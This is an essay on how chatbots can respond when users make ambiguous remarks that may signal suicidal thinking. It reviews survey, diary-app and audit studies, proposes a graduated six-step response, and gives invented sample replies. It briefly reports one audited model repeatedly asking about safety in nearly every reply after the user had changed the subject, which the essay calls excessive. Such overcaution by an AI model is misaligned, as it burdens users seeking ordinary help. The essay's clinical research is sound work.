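For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis what they did next. The researchers collected written accounts from 53 US adults, most of whom had used ChatGPT, and interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates.

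About a third of the adults had turned to AI because they feared people would judge them, and 26% because they did not want to be a burden. Afterwards, 60% took a step known to help in a crisis: 22% used a coping skill, 20% sought professional care, and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Another 16% went to sleep. Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had kept recommending one. One person grew frustrated because it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline".

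These people were recruited through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, and nearly four in five were satisfied with the conversation they described. Only four had been actively suicidal when they turned to AI. People whose conversations went very badly may not have been able or willing to answer a survey. The survey also had no comparison group, so some of the 60% might have called a friend anyway.

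The survey suggests that a phone number is a poor substitute for finding out whom the person might talk to, though it doesn't show that helplines are useless. Ajmani and colleagues propose that a chatbot should serve as a bridge, making the person readier to take a helpful step and less likely to take a harmful one. The experts they interviewed suggested asking whether the person has somewhere or someone to go to tomorrow, listing people who might be supportive, or practising what to say to one of them. These suggestions are especially useful in unclear cases because a chatbot can follow them without deciding whether the person is in danger.

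### One attempt at a graded response

A chatbot can also vary how strongly it responds. *SLIP & ETHICS* (Kim, 2026) describes a system for a Korean diary app with three responses: none, soft and hard. A soft response is a gentle check-in, such as asking whether the writer is sleeping well. A hard response shows crisis resources and alerts the app's staff, without naming the user.

A language model first scores each entry for emotional intensity and narrative energy. Very low scores on both trigger a hard response. Very high scores trigger only a soft one, because excitement may be healthy, and a second model can cancel that response after reading the entry in context. Warning tags, such as one for hopelessness, can raise the response level. The system also checks the past seven days, so a recent hard response leads to a soft one even if today's entry seems fine.

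The evidence is thin. The app had ten users over ten weeks, and the graded responses were active for only 36 entries. Of these, 32 led to no response, four to a soft one and none to a hard one, so the study does not show how real users react to the strongest response.

Kim also tested 91 invented entries. The system did not intervene in any of the ten entries by a healthy writer absorbed in creative work. But it also did not intervene on eight consecutive days when another invented writer hardly slept, spent impulsively and stopped taking medication. With added tags for such behaviour and a larger model, it caught six of the eight days. The system also missed "I wish tomorrow morning wouldn't come" in a diary written to represent someone affected by trauma. This is close to passive suicidal ideation, and a soft response would have been most useful for unclear remarks of this sort.

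### A graduated response

Together with clinical practice, these studies suggest six steps for an assistant that has some reason for concern but can't tell whether the user is in danger:

1. **Stay in the conversation.** The assistant answers whatever it safely can.
2. **Say what is unclear.** It tells the user which remark it could not interpret, without announcing a diagnosis.
3. **Ask one direct question.** If suicide is the concern, it uses the word or an equally plain one.
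4. **Leave out method detail, whatever the answer.** A reassuring answer does not unlock a dose.
5. **Offer help without ending the chat.** A person the user already knows may be a better first suggestion than a number, unless the danger is immediate.
6. **Reconsider as the evidence changes.** The answer, or a new detail, can move the response up or down.

Not every dark remark needs all six. The third step is for cases in which the answer would change what the assistant does next.

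The steps differ in how much evidence supports them:

| Step | Basis outside chatbots | Evidence from chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | Crisis-line practice | Users describe refusals as painful, but staying without guidance did not make replies safer |
| Say what is unclear | NHS England's advice on vague remarks | TrajSafe's probing questions are similar, but its tests covered misuse |
| Ask directly | Studies finding that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts | Only as part of the clinicians' protocol |
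| Leave out method detail | Safety plans, which put the means out of reach | Tests of whether chatbots withhold it, with no measure of harm prevented |
| Offer help and keep talking | Crisis lines and gatekeeper training | The clinicians' protocol, and a survey with no comparison group |
| Reconsider | Follow-up by clinicians | A diary app with ten users |

The whole sequence is therefore a proposal. The best-tested part is the combination of asking, acknowledging distress and offering help in the clinicians' protocol, but a language model judged the results.

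How far the assistant goes should depend on the widower's answer to the direct question. If he says he only misses his wife, the assistant can go back to talking about her. If he says he has thought of suicide, it can ask the follow-up questions that crisis-line counsellors ask, then help him choose a small step, such as giving the painkillers to a neighbour. If he intends to act tonight, the reply should be short and focus only on getting him to safety, including through emergency services if he can't keep himself safe.

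### First replies to the three chats

The following replies are invented, and nobody has tested them. The first is for the widower at three months, who has just written that he wants to be with his wife again:

> Three months is not long after losing someone you shared a home with. I'm not sure what you mean by being with her again. Do you miss her and wish she were here, or have you been having thoughts of ending your life? You can tell me if it's both, and we can keep talking about her whatever the answer is.

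The question includes both meanings, so he can say yes without correcting the assistant. He may find it blunt, but it is kinder than treating him as suicidal without asking. The app could show a banner beside the reply, which has little downside and lets the assistant focus the reply on him.

The novelist has written the same line for Martin, her widowed character. Her chat so far gives the assistant almost no reason to worry about her, so it has no need to ask about her safety:

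> That works well as a last line because it's so plain. It could also mean either that Martin wants her back or that he wants to die, and the reader will carry that doubt into the next chapter. Which do you have in mind? If it's the second, you could plant a detail earlier, such as the calendar he has stopped turning.

This is a question about the book, one an editor could easily ask a novelist. The assistant may also learn from her answer whether later scenes are likely to involve suicide, without suggesting that Martin's thoughts are hers.

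The man with the companion bot has written the line at one in the morning about a woman who is alive. The uncertainty here is mostly about what the nightly chats are doing to him:

> You still miss her a lot, and it's a hard hour to be missing someone. I only know the part of your life you write about here, so I can't tell whether these talks help you or just keep you awake. Does anyone else know how much this hurts?

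If he answers that nobody does, the bot has information it could not get by counting his messages. If he says his friend Dan is sick of hearing about it, he has at least one friend. The bot does not claim in its reply that it has been waiting for him or will be lonely when he goes. If his answer is bleak, or he has said anything else about not wanting to live, the bot should ask him about suicide as directly as the assistant asked the widower.

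### "I'm fine, it's just a story"

Suppose the novelist later asks how many pills would kill someone of her own height and weight. Martin is tall and seventy, so the question no longer fits him. The assistant steps outside the story, says so, and asks whether she is having thoughts of killing herself. She answers, "I'm fine, it's just a story."

> Thanks for telling me. I asked because your question was about someone your size, not Martin. I'll leave out the drug and the dose, as I would in any story, because they would be just as dangerous in real life. The scene can work without them. We could stay on his hands or the chair he keeps looking at. If any of this is ever about you as well, you can tell me, even in the middle of a chapter. Shall we go on to his sister finding the door unlocked?

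In this reply, the assistant believes her enough to keep working on the book. It doesn't ask her to prove that she is a writer, since a careful liar could do that and a real novelist might be offended and refuse. It also doesn't suggest that a better explanation would get her the number. If she drops the scene and asks about the number again, the assistant could ask her what is happening tonight.

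The widower might not answer at all. He writes that he would rather not get into it, and asks how to wash a wool jumper:

> That's all right. You can wash the jumper on the wool setting with cold water and a little wool detergent, then dry it flat. I asked because I couldn't tell whether you were safe, and I still can't. If you do have thoughts of ending your life, you can tell me, and in the US you can call or text 988 at any hour. Who would you least mind ringing on a bad evening?

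The assistant answers his question about the jumper first, so he gets help even though he hasn't answered the assistant's own question. It acknowledges that its question is still open but doesn't repeat it. It then asks about someone he might ring, which he may find easier to answer. If he had mentioned leftover painkillers earlier, the reply could also suggest handing them in at a pharmacy, which would be sensible whether or not he is at risk.

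The man with the companion bot might reply that he doesn't want to talk to anyone else, which is close to what the simulated user in the audit said. The bot should not accept that role, but it can stay:

> I'm happy to keep talking about her. I shouldn't be the only one you tell, though, because I can't see how tired you look or turn up with dinner. What makes it hard to tell someone you know? If it's finding the words, we could write two lines to Dan now, and you could decide tomorrow whether to send them.

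The chatbots in the audit hardly ever asked the question about what makes it hard. The message to Dan is a small version of the bridge that the experts recommended. A bot that gave the same speech every night would soon annoy the user, so after this it could ask now and then whether he had sent the message.

### How caution should fade

A reassuring answer should lower an assistant's concern, but often by less than one might expect. Suppose there is a 12% chance that a user is in danger and the assistant asks. Suppose also that half of the people in danger admit it, and that 98% of the people who are safe say they are fine. After a denial, the chance of danger is

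(0.12 × 0.50) ÷ (0.12 × 0.50 + 0.88 × 0.98) ≈ 0.065

The denial nearly halves the chance that the person is in danger, to 6.5%. If 80% of people in danger would deny it, the chance falls only to about 10%. If half of those in danger say yes and only 2% of the others do, a yes raises the chance to 77%. These numbers are invented, but they show that asking is useful mainly because some people say yes. Asking again without new information achieves little, because someone who hid the truth once will probably hide it again, and someone who was telling the truth will feel disbelieved.

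Other evidence can be more reassuring than a denial. If the widower mentions that he has handed in the painkillers and is collecting his grandchildren on Sunday, that suggests he has given up a means of suicide and is now planning ahead. He could be making it up, but he had no particular reason to mention it.

How long caution should last depends on what caused it. The following is a suggestion based on the clinical evidence about how quickly moods change and how long a plan can last:

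| What has happened | What the assistant does next |
|---|---|
| An unclear remark, then a plausible and harmless explanation | Returns to normal at once, and asks again only if something new appears |
| An unclear remark, with no answer | Helps as usual, and returns to the question once, when the subject comes up again or the chat is ending |
| Suicidal thoughts without a plan or intent | Checks in again later in the chat and at the start of the next one |
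| A plan, a date or access to the means | Stays careful until the user describes what has changed, even if the mood improves |
| A request for method detail | Goes on leaving it out |

A change of subject doesn't show that a user is safe. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, the scripted user turned from suicide to medieval history and never said whether they were safe. GPT-5.6 Luna still asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies about castles and food, compared with 0.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Because the user hadn't answered, it was reasonable for Luna to ask again, but probably not in nearly every reply. The script didn't allow the user to say something like "I'm all right now, my sister is here", so the audit provides no evidence about how chatbots cut back on safety questions after such reassurance.

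Kim's diary system has two useful rules for when to become less cautious. It cancels a warning about high energy only when a second model gives a reason, and it stays on alert for up to a week after a hard response. A third rule would be bad for mourners because it automatically gives a hard response on the third day in a row that calls for at least a soft one. A widower who wrote sadly on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday would get crisis resources on Wednesday, even if that entry was no more worrying than the first two. Kim's invented diarist affected by trauma received soft responses to 81% of 31 entries and hard responses to only 3%, which is difficult to reconcile with this rule if the entries were daily.

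A repeated phrase should count for less once the user has explained it. Suppose the widower says on Monday that by being with his wife he means in heaven, after a natural death many years from now. If he uses the same words on Tuesday, the assistant doesn't need to ask again unless he adds a date.

Any note the system keeps for later chats should include his explanation. Otherwise he would have to reassure the assistant again every evening, and might reasonably stop mentioning her.
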